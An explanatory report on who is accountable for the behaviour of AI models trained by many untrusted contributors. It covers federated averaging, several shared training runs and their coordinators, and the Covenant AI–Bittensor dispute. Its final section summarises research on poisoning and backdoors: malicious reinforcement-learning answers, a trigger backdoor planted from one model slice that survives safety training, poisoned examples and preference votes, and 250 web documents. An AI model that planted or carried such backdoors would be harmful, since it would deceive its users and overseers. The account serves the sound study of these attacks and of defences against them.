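# Accountability for Model Behaviour When Many Untrusted Contributors Train the Model

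## Training by many parties, and what accountability requires

In shared training, many parties contribute to building one AI model. A contributor may supply text, computing time, changes to the model's parameters, or a finished model for others to build on. In the more open projects, the contributors neither know nor trust one another. Most of the models that people use still come from single companies. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a report for the Decentralization Research Center, Vance-Law and Bligen (2026) found that chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist nearly everywhere else. But shared projects have already produced language models with tens of billions of parameters, and when one of those models causes harm, it is often unclear who should be held accountable.

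A model can behave badly even when a contributor did exactly the work it declared. An investigator who establishes both facts may still not know who is accountable for the behaviour.

### What training does

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training requires a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. In pretraining, the long first phase on a huge body of text, the usual loss is the cross-entropy. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an average over every position in every passage. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half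 and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss a little. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh batches of text. The model's behaviour depends on the parameters these steps produce, not on rules written by hand, so anyone who can influence the steps can influence the behaviour.

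When several contributors hold the data, each can take its own steps from a common starting point, and then somebody has to combine the results. The party that sets the rules of a shared run (the data, the code, who may join, what counts, what comes out at the end) is the coordinator. The classic way of combining is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. In round $t$ the coordinator sends the current parameters $w_t$ to $K$ contributors. Contributor $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, trains on them for a while and arrives at its own version, $w^k_{t+1}$. The new shared model is the weighted mean of those versions:

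$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w^k_{t+1}-w_t$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, and $\Delta_k$ is the update, or change, that contributor $k$ proposes. An update that sums many local steps is often called a pseudo-gradient (usually with the sign reversed). An aggregation rule is any formula that combines many updates into one change, and this is one of the simplest.

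Take a model with a single parameter, now at 2.0, and three contributors:

| Contributor | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.1 | 2.6 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| Ben | 300 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Chloe | 600 | 0.6 | 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.06, so the shared parameter moves to 2.06. Ana's and Ben's data push it in opposite directions, and their effects cancel out. Such differences between honest contributors are normal and are called heterogeneity. Nobody can tell from the result who sent what, because the parameter would also have moved to 2.06 if Ana had sent 0 and Chloe +0.2. The plain formula also doesn't limit the size of anyone's update, so Ana, with a tenth of the data, could move the parameter to 5 by sending +30.

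Engineers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or because its machine is broken. Ana could also register under fifty false names, called Sybil identities, to gain more weight. Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or updates. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) gives the textbook case from image recognition, where an attacker tampers with its local data or local model so that the shared model mislabels one chosen object. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so the model can look ordinary the rest of the time.

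### The forms of shared training

Federated learning leaves the data where it is. McMahan and colleagues designed it for phones, and Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, describes how it works for face recognition. Phones receive the model's weights, train on their owners' faces, and send back updates to be merged. Luo and colleagues define the method by organisational boundaries, with data staying with its owners and only model updates crossing between them, so it also suits hospitals or national institutes. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. The sites contributed unequally. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its peer.

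In a permissionless training run, anyone who meets the technical requirements may join without vetting. Limited bandwidth used to rule this out for large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years if contributors exchanged gradients after every batch. Contributors can exchange less data by taking up to 500 local steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality, and by compressing what they send. Such methods produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026), and Pluralis-8B, which was trained on 330 machines that each held only a slice of the model (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet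 had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models. It also found that the computation used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a person scores them, and an update to the model makes the better answers more probable. This work is easy to divide among machines. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a trainer, which changes the parameters, and "rollout actors", which generate the answers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model of the same name, for which strangers' machines wrote the answers and trusted central machines computed the updates. Other designs have no central trainer. In *Sharing is Caring* (Gensyn AI team,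 2025), every node keeps its own model and shares only its answers, and thousands of community machines took part in a demonstration. Contributors to that system send only text, so there is no update to inspect, but the text can still do harm. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* consist entirely of maliciously written answers.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which a crowd can supply. Some people write example answers. Others compare two answers and mark the better one, and the coordinator trains on their choices. These contributors don't change the model's parameters directly, but together they determine what the training treats as a good answer. The AI Alliance lists preference and feedback data among the contributions partners may offer to Tapestry, and it asks them to describe the data's ownership, licence, quality and permitted uses.

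A model merge requires no joint training run. Someone combines the weights of published models arithmetically, often by little more than averaging, with little or no further training. A merge can also combine adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that change how a base model behaves. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, a large weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a thickness (or "rank") of 8, the adapter has about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

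Whether averaging two models works can depend on whether they started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks had started from different random parameters, averaging them produced a bad model. When they had started from the same ones, the average did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. Plain averaging is therefore more likely to work on models descended from the same base model. The people who published the models used in a merge may never learn that they contributed to it.

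People use "distributed" and "decentralised" almost interchangeably, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines distributed training as one party's run spread over several distant sites, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and decentralised training as a run that uses computing power from a community of contributors and has no central coordinating entity. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no protocol had fully met the requirement to have no central coordinator by 2025. Their own example of decentralised training, INTELLECT-1, admitted only whitelisted participants, as Lidin and colleagues point out. Newer projects also have coordinators. A gatekeeper service admits machines to Pluralis-8B, and Tapestry integrates contributions centrally, although it promises "no single authority over the run".

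For accountability, the number of parties training a model seems to matter more than the number of locations. If one company trains a model across ten data centres, there is still only one company to sue. When many contributors train it, responsibility can be divided among them, even though there is still a coordinator.

### Why a disposition is hard to inspect

Accountability for a model's behaviour is mostly accountability for its dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across many situations, including rare ones. Examples would be agreeing with whatever the user believes, or taking fire hazards lightly.

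A tester can measure a model's error rate fairly easily by asking it 10,000 questions and calculating the share it gets wrong. This method often misses rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, yet a service with a million conversations a day would give that advice about ten times a day. Backdoors are even harder to find this way, because a tester who does not know the trigger has almost no chance of typing it.

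An auditor cannot rely on asking the model about its values. When Tapestry's researchers continued a model's pretraining on culturally grounded data, its answers to values surveys changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. An auditor who saw only the surveys would have reported a change that users did not encounter. The auditor also cannot just look up a disposition in the weights, because no single parameter holds it.

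### Four conditions of accountability

Holding somebody accountable for what a model does requires four things:

1. Identification: outsiders can find out who contributed to the model and who coordinated the work.
2. Attribution: someone can connect the behaviour to what a particular party did.
3. Answerability: a court, a regulator or a contract can make that party explain itself and pay for the harm.
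4. Correction: a responsible party has the power to change the model, or withdraw it, so that the behaviour stops.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a household assistant how to keep a flat warm during a power cut. The assistant suggests lighting a charcoal grill in the living room with the windows shut. The family does so and ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

If one company built the assistant, the company's name is on the product. The company chose every document and ran every training step, so the family does not need to know which documents led to the advice, which may be hard even for the company's engineers to work out. The company has assets and insurers, and a court can order it to hand over its records. It can also block the answer the same afternoon and later replace the model on its own servers.

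Now suppose a small foundation coordinated the training, and forty contributors sent in updates, most of them under an account name. The foundation averaged the updates, deleted them and published the weights. A firm that had no part in this built the assistant on those weights.

The account names may not identify anyone. Federated averaging does not require the sender's identity, so contributors could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a benefit, and it is one for people whose private messages are the training data. But *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) notes that anonymity also allows malicious participants to poison a system without accountability. And because one person can create several accounts, known as Sybil identities, the forty accounts might belong to only four people.

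Attribution can fail even if every contributor signs with a real name. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates after applying them, and countless combinations of updates could produce the same average, as with the 2.06. *ProToken* (2026) proposes a way to trace a federated language model's answers to its contributors, since it is unclear which of them influenced any given response. It reports no known earlier work on that specific problem. Attribution is harder without a central server because, as *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) explains, influence must be traced as it spreads through the network, using only what individual participants can see. There may also be no culprit, a situation philosophers call the problem of many hands. Perhaps thirty contributors each had a few camping stories in their data, all thirty did the work they had declared, and the advice came from the mixture.

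*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that if one hospital's poor data lead to the mistreatment of patients, and the developers cannot trace the error, it may be impossible to hold that hospital responsible or to deter others from supplying poor data. Tracing the error would not always be enough, because the contributor could be a student with one graphics card in a country whose courts the family cannot reach. The foundation can explain what it did but may have no money for compensation. The firm that sold the assistant can pay, but it never saw the training, so it cannot explain much.

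The remaining problem is how to correct a faulty model. According to the same article, when developers of a medical model cannot tell which site caused a fault, they may have to redesign the whole model and withdraw it from every hospital, which can disrupt patients' care. Those developers at least know where the copies are. The foundation can publish a repaired version of its model, but it cannot recall the copies that strangers have already downloaded. In a design like that of Pluralis-8B, no contributor holds the complete weights, so none can retrain the model alone. For a true peer-to-peer network, Kryś and colleagues foresee training with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They add that developers of decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off-switch and have no clear solution for it.

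## Who controls what in a shared training run

Kryś and colleagues worry about a network where training continues and there is nobody to turn to, but such a network is still mostly hypothetical. In the shared runs that have produced working language models, identifiable people made most of the decisions that shape a model. They chose the data, wrote the code, set the terms for joining, decided which updates would count, did the final fine-tuning and published the weights. One party can control some of these things but not others. Several projects call themselves "permissionless", but the word describes only the terms for joining.

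### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, a company founded by Sam Dare, released Covenant-72B in March 2026 with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Its developers, Lidin and colleagues, describe its training as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet up to that time. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without applying, but that requirement excluded nearly everyone who did not own or rent data-centre equipment.

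The team alone chose the training data, about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text from a public collection called DCLM. It converted the text to tokens in advance and put the pieces in online storage. Each peer, as the project calls its contributors, downloaded the pieces assigned to it. In every round a peer took 30 training steps within a 20-minute window, compressed its update more than 146-fold and uploaded it. A validator then picked at most 20 updates, using a scoring method called Gauntlet that mainly checks whether an update lowers the loss. On average 24.4 peers were active in a round and 16.9 had their updates used, so about three submissions in ten had no effect on the model. The system also rescaled updates by their size before averaging them, so Ana could not have taken over this model by sending +30.

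The team kept adjusting the run while it was under way. When fewer peers joined than planned, it held the learning rate (the size of each training step) flat for 13,500 steps so that training could last longer. Later, when the loss stopped falling, the team cut the multiplier on each round's combined update from 1 to 0.65, so the same updates moved the model about a third less. Peers apply the combined update to their own copies of the model, so a change like this works only if they all keep running the team's current code.

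The peers' identities are less clear. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 peers by their identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They call 70 a lower bound because an identifier can change hands during the run. But 70 could be too high if some participants each held several identifiers, known as Sybil identities.

For the last phase of pretraining, Covenant AI switched to 14.2 billion tokens of a blend it had put together, about 27 per cent of it instructions and the rest synthetic web text, code, maths and ordinary web pages. The team then took the model offline and fine-tuned it, without the peers, on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, maths and similar examples. This fine-tuning data made up only a little over 1 per cent of the model's training text, but it turned a text predictor into an assistant. If the assistant that recommended the charcoal grill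 had come from a run like this, an investigator might well start with the fine-tuning data, which no outside peer had handled.

Covenant AI published the intermediate, final and fine-tuned weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. On standard tests the model comes out roughly level with two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The figures are percentages:

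| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), before fine-tuning | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), before fine-tuning | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations), before fine-tuning | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths), chat version | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions), chat version | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |

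LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, so the comparison puts Covenant-72B years behind the best models of 2026. Covenant-72B was trained on less text than either (1.1 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion for K2 and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2), and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Covenant-72B is a large improvement on earlier runs over the internet. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model whose coordinators admitted only whitelisted participants, scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B's clearest win over the centrally trained models is in following instructions, a skill the team worked on by itself.

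### Pluralis-8B and its gatekeeper

The company Pluralis Research wanted to show that training does not need data-centre chips. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, it used a system called Agora to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Most of the 330 contributed machines had consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were connected at any one time.

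Agora divides the model into seven consecutive stages. The first turns tokens into lists of numbers, the five middle stages transform those lists, and the last produces the predictions and calculates the loss. According to Avraham and colleagues, who built the system, contributors could join only the middle stages, which hold 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own machines in each middle stage. It also chose the training text and how to divide it. A contributor's graphics card received and returned lists of numbers, and handled neither the text nor the predictions.

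Pluralis also controlled the averaging, which ran only on its own machines. Copies of the same stage diverge during training, so every 20 steps Agora averages a twentieth of their parameters. Avraham and colleagues justify using only Pluralis's machines by reliability, because if a contributor disconnected halfway through, its part of the average would be lost. A newcomer downloaded its stage from a checkpoint that Pluralis had saved. This copy was usually out of date, and when it was, the average excluded the newcomer's parameters for the first 500 steps.

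The contributors never had the full weights, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and could have put the pieces together. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, which can hardly have been true of Pluralis. They later concede that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They aim to build a protocol that will one day work without such nodes.

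Every contributor had to get past a service called the Authorizer, which Pluralis also ran. It works roughly like this:

1. A machine asks to join, and the Authorizer checks its capability. In this run it needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.
2. An integrity check establishes that the machine is running an unmodified copy of the software. Somebody with an altered copy could corrupt gradients or poison the shared weights.
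3. A reachability check establishes that other machines can connect to it.
4. For accountability, the machine has to authenticate itself, which allows Pluralis to bar it later, along with any others under the same identity.
5. The machine waits in a queue and downloads its part of the model in the meantime. The Authorizer chooses its stage, usually one that is short of capacity.
6. The Authorizer issues a credential, a small digital document that ties the machine's identity to a public key and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key of its own.
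7. When two machines connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential. Each must also sign its opening messages with the private key that matches its own credential, so a stolen copy of a credential is useless by itself. Neither has to contact the Authorizer to do this.
8. The credential soon expires. To expel a machine, Pluralis declines to renew it.

In the last two steps, the operator decides which machines are in the network, and the machines enforce that decision among themselves by checking credentials. Routing every connection through a central server would make the network constantly dependent on that server, while leaving connections unchecked would let an expelled machine contact honest ones directly. Expulsion doesn't take full effect immediately, because an expelled machine can keep using its old credential until it expires.

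The Authorizer rejected 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million join requests, but some clients sent thousands of requests each, so that figure overstates how exclusive the run was. Counted by internet address, 208 of 612 clients got in at least once. Nearly nine in ten rejections happened because the run was full, and fewer than one in 200 involved problems such as modified software, blocked connections or invalid access tokens. Pluralis could change the hardware requirements, the rate of admission and the cap on numbers during the run.

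The accountability check provides only limited accountability. Pluralis can use it to identify which account to exclude, but the family with carbon monoxide poisoning would need a person's name. A separate monitoring program helps somewhat by recording which machines were present and when. The network itself loses its record of a machine soon after the machine leaves, so anyone reconstructing the membership later depends on Pluralis's database. Once a machine has joined, Pluralis cannot log into it to see what it is doing.

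### Other ways to divide the work

Outside contributors to INTELLECT-2, the reasoning model that Jaghouar and colleagues described, only generated answers to maths and coding problems. The company Prime Intellect chose the problems and the starting model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. It used a method called TOPLOC to check that the answers came from the right model, and scored them before training on them. Unlike Covenant-72B peers, the contributors could not directly propose changes to the model's parameters.

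People can have a lot of influence on a model without lending any computing power. In 2023, volunteers for an older project, OpenAssistant, organised by the German non-profit LAION, wrote about 161,000 messages, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. More than 13,500 people took part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The organisers wrote the guidelines, chose the base models and did the training.

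These volunteers probably had more influence on how their assistant behaved than the honest peers of Covenant-72B had on theirs. An honest peer runs prescribed code on assigned text, so if it had stayed at home and another had taken its place, the model would have come out much the same. A volunteer who writes a reply to somebody in distress decides what the model will imitate. (A dishonest peer is a different matter, since it can send any update it likes.)

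People who use Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, provide the training data by typing, and Google does not see the text. Google controls almost everything else. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes how Google's engineers write the training task, its servers select from phones that are idle and charging, and its staff test the result before it goes to users. The phones take part anonymously, so the system uses attestation, a signed statement from each phone that it is a genuine device running the genuine app. A user who types something odd may affect the keyboard very slightly, but it is still clearly Google's product.

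### Two projects that are still starting

When the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, it complained that anyone can download open-weight models, but the institutions that made them still decide about data, objectives, architecture and evaluation. The Alliance wants to open up those decisions as well. Tapestry's partners exchange weights and may also contribute their less sensitive data to a shared collection.

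Integration stays central, though. In the AI Alliance's first reported trials, halving the number of merges between sites made the result about a third worse, so whoever sets the merge schedule has a good deal of power over the model and over how much the sites learn from one another. Setting the schedule seems to fall to a provisional work group on base-model training. The AI Alliance lets this group choose the starting model and decide how shared training will improve it. BharatGen, an Indian AI company, has begun co-leading the work on distributed training.

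In the last step of Tapestry, each partner may turn the shared model into a version that it fully owns and controls, and adjust that version to its own priorities. If a national health service fine-tuned its own version and patients came to harm, it could not easily blame the consortium for the fine-tuning. It might be able to blame the consortium for the base model, but that depends on rules that were still being drafted in September 2026, when the project's data governance requirements were at version 0.1.

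CrowdGPT is a much smaller project. Volunteers lend computing power, and the project provides the rest. According to its model card, *Crowd-v1* (2026), the project has fixed the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the volunteers' software and the random starting weights, and has published them under the permissive MIT licence. Volunteers can compare a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, to check that they all start with the same weights.

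The card is inconsistent about the number of weights. Its listed layer sizes add up to 657,787,392 parameters, but the text also gives a figure of 502 million, which fits the stated file size of about 1 GB. The card credits the project to a single author under the handle Vxtzq. The model is untrained, so nobody can yet be harmed by following its advice. But if the project succeeds, the coordinator could be as hard to identify as the contributors.

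### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI controlled its model but not the network the training run depended on. That network, Bittensor, is a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. Projects run "subnets" on it and receive newly issued tokens, called emissions. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3, where payment gave strangers a reason to lend expensive machines.

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the model's release, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network. Three people jointly hold the keys that authorise network upgrades, but Dare called this arrangement a façade behind which Steeves made changes whenever he liked. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate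 its own channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to put pressure on the company. Unchained reported that emissions were the team's income, so suspending them would have been the most serious of these actions.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because, by his account, they were not running. The sales had changed emissions only as anyone's trades do, and they came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a channel, and said that Dare had been removing honest criticism. He said he did not know what the infrastructure charge meant, and he did not answer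 the question of who really controls network upgrades.

The two accounts of the money overlap. Dare said that Steeves had cut off the emissions, and Steeves said that he had sold tokens and that selling tokens changes emissions. If Steeves is right, he used no special privilege, but a large investor on such a network can still reduce a project's income by selling. The deleted posts show that he had at least one power over the channel that ordinary users lack. Dare's larger claim, about upgrades, rests on Dare's word and Steeves's silence, which is weak evidence either way.

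Dare also had financial power. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million as it left, and the price of the currency fell sharply. Some users complained that the company had left without telling its community first.

In the reports of the quarrel, neither man suggests that Steeves shaped the model's behaviour by choosing the training data or altering the weights. He may have been able to cut off the project's funding, but Covenant AI made the model. The reports also do not mention the 70 or so peers having any part in the decision to leave. Since the weights were already public under an open licence, neither side could have taken the model back.

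### Is nobody in charge?

The table shows who controlled each decision. It leaves out CrowdGPT, which has published a starting point but no trained model.

| Run | Data | Code | Who may join | Which contributions count | Final fine-tuning | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Anyone with eight B200 chips | A validator, up to 20 updates a round | Covenant AI, offline | Covenant AI, open licence |
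| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Pluralis | Machines that pass the Authorizer, about 60 at a time | Admitted machines, averaged by Pluralis | None; pretraining only | Pluralis had machines in every stage |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect set the problems, strangers wrote answers | Prime Intellect | Open to outside machines | Prime Intellect, after checks | The run was itself fine-tuning | Prime Intellect |
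| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | The organisers | Open to volunteers | Volunteers' ratings and moderators | The organisers | The organisers |
| Gboard | People typing on their phones | Google | Genuine phones that Google's servers select | Google | Google | Google |
| Tapestry | Partners | The project, in the open | Consortium partners | Central integration | Each partner, for its own version | Shared base, partner-owned versions |

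People who say that nobody is in charge of a permissionless run are partly right, because the coordinator doesn't own the machines and can't order anyone to stay. When too few peers turned up, Covenant AI had to rewrite its training schedule. When many contributors left Pluralis-8B at once, around step 40,000, the loss got worse for a while and then recovered. Contributors as a group can slow a run or deprive it of the machines it needs, which data centre staff can't do as easily to their employer.

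But the power to leave is different from the power to decide what a model learns. The contributors to Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B did not choose any of the training text or control the rules for combining their updates. Covenant AI did the fine-tuning that made its model an assistant, and Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off the first stage. The claim that "nobody is in charge" is therefore false for these two models, though it is closer to true for the hardware.

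Avraham and colleagues are openly trying to make their own machines unnecessary, and they may succeed. Even without the operator's machines, somebody would still have to pick the text, decide when to change a learning rate and fix faults in the code. For nobody to be in charge, the contributors would need a way of settling such questions that no founder, large investor or small group of key holders could override. Bittensor promised something like this for its network, but its most prominent builder left because, in Dare's view, it had never existed.

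## How contributions change a model's behaviour, by design and by accident

A contributor who breaks the rules of a shared run can strongly influence how the model behaves. Researchers have measured this by attacking their own small models, usually letting the attacker control only one thing, such as some of the answers or one slice of the model. A contributor can also change a model's behaviour by accident, sometimes without doing anything wrong.

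### Poisoned answers

*Hail to the Thief*, by Nikolay Blagoev, Oğuzhan Ersoy and Lydia Chen, tests how much harm maliciously written answers can do in decentralised reinforcement learning. The training method is a common one called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). An answer typically scores 1 if its format and final result are right and 0 if they aren't. GRPO then compares each answer $i$ with the whole group of answers to the same prompt, by calculating an "advantage" from its score $r_i$:

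$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training makes every token of a +1 answer more probable and every token of a −1 answer less probable. If a right answer opens with an irrelevant slogan, the slogan gets the same +1 as the arithmetic.

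Blagoev's team trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and made one malicious, so a quarter of the shared answers came from the attacker. The attacker could not change the other three models directly. The table shows what those models learned from the attacker's answers and how well two defences worked.

| What the attacker put in its answers | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
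|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant slogan | In almost all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Attack worked until round 50, then faded |
| An outside software library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

In the token check, each honest node runs an incoming answer through its own copy of the model and rejects the answer if any token falls outside the 50 most probable at that point. This catches a slogan unrelated to the text before it, but not a "5" after "2 + 2 =", which a small model might well write by itself, or a long answer that the model did write. The check also requires every node to hold the same model.

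The other defence uses a separate model with 14 billion parameters as a judge, which cancels the score of any answer it classes as malicious. This judge let through fewer than 4 per cent of the answers with slogans or false sums, but it also rejected about a quarter of a set of good, honest solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96 per cent of the honest solutions, but also 37 per cent of the answers with slogans. Neither defence could stop needlessly long answers, because a long correct answer is not obviously an attack. A cap on length would help.

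The attackers in these tests did not try to get round the defences. Someone who knew about the judge could try to write an answer that manipulates it into approval, but Blagoev's team left that for later work. The models were small, although the attacks also worked on a version with 3 billion parameters. Attackers who made up a very small share of the participants failed when everybody answered the same questions, but when contributors chose their own questions, a smaller share of attackers did almost as well as a larger one.

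### One slice of the model

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker can plant a behaviour in a model while holding only a middle slice of it, like the slices that outside contributors to Pluralis-8B held. They divided Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with a billion parameters, into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. They then trained the whole model on conversations about finance.

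The attacker had used the public base model to prepare a change to its stage in advance, then added the change gradually during training. It was designed to make the model comply with dangerous requests whenever a trigger word appeared. With the trigger in the prompt, the share of safe responses fell from 80 per cent to 6 per cent. The loss on held-out data was almost the same as in a clean run, so a coordinator watching the usual graphs would not have noticed the attack.

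Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of dangerous requests. It seems to have survived because the attacker inserted it gradually, since the same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had inserted the whole change at the start.

This experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the attacker knew exactly which layers it held. The attacker also needed the finished base model to prepare the change. An attacker in a pretraining run like Pluralis-8B's would not have had one.

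### Poisoned examples and votes

Federated instruction tuning uses federated learning to fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack that takes almost no skill. Malicious contributors replace their datasets with unaligned ones, which a program can generate, and then train as normal. The attack significantly damaged the safety of the shared model, and the server could hardly distinguish malicious contributors from honest ones by comparing the models they sent in.

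The proposed repair is for the server to generate its own examples of good behaviour after the shared training and fine-tune the model on them. The paper reports that this works well, and a coordinator could do it without identifying the attackers. But this attack uses no trigger, so the damage shows up in ordinary conversations, where the coordinator can find it and check whether the repair worked. The 60 per cent in Ersoy's experiment suggests that a hidden backdoor is harder to repair this way.

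Volunteers like OpenAssistant's supply both examples and votes on answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker can poison both, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The poisoned examples showed the model complying with harmful requests that ended in a certain phrase. The poisoned votes favoured the worse answer over the better one whenever the phrase was present.

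Of the 24,500 training examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 per cent of those refusals, or 90 examples, was enough on its own to make the phrase work more than 90 per cent of the time. Training on honest votes then reduced the rate to nearly zero, both with DPO, which trains the model directly on the votes, and with PPO, which uses the votes to train a reward model that scores the main model's answers.

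A few poisoned votes could bring the backdoor back, even though that result might lead a coordinator to conclude it was gone. After DPO on the smallest model, poisoning up to 4 per cent of the refusals alone had no effect, but poisoning 1.5 per cent of the votes alone gave the attack a success rate of 92.8 per cent. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the votes gave a rate of 100 per cent. With PPO, poisoning even 5 per cent of the votes alone did almost nothing. When the attacker had also poisoned the examples, the larger models became vulnerable, but the smallest remained resistant.

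These combined results assume a single attacker who uses the same phrase throughout. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who used different phrases and did not know about each other, and the phrase planted later, through the votes, had the larger effect. In the DPO version, the answers' average score from an honest reward model was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the phrase from the examples and −5.23 with the phrase from the votes. So coordinators should probably worry less about two strangers who happen to poison the same project than about one person who can both write examples and rank answers, perhaps under two names.

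### A few hundred documents

People can also poison a training run they have never heard of, because most pretraining text comes from the web. Poisoning would be hard if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, since even 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is more than anyone could easily plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained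 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000.

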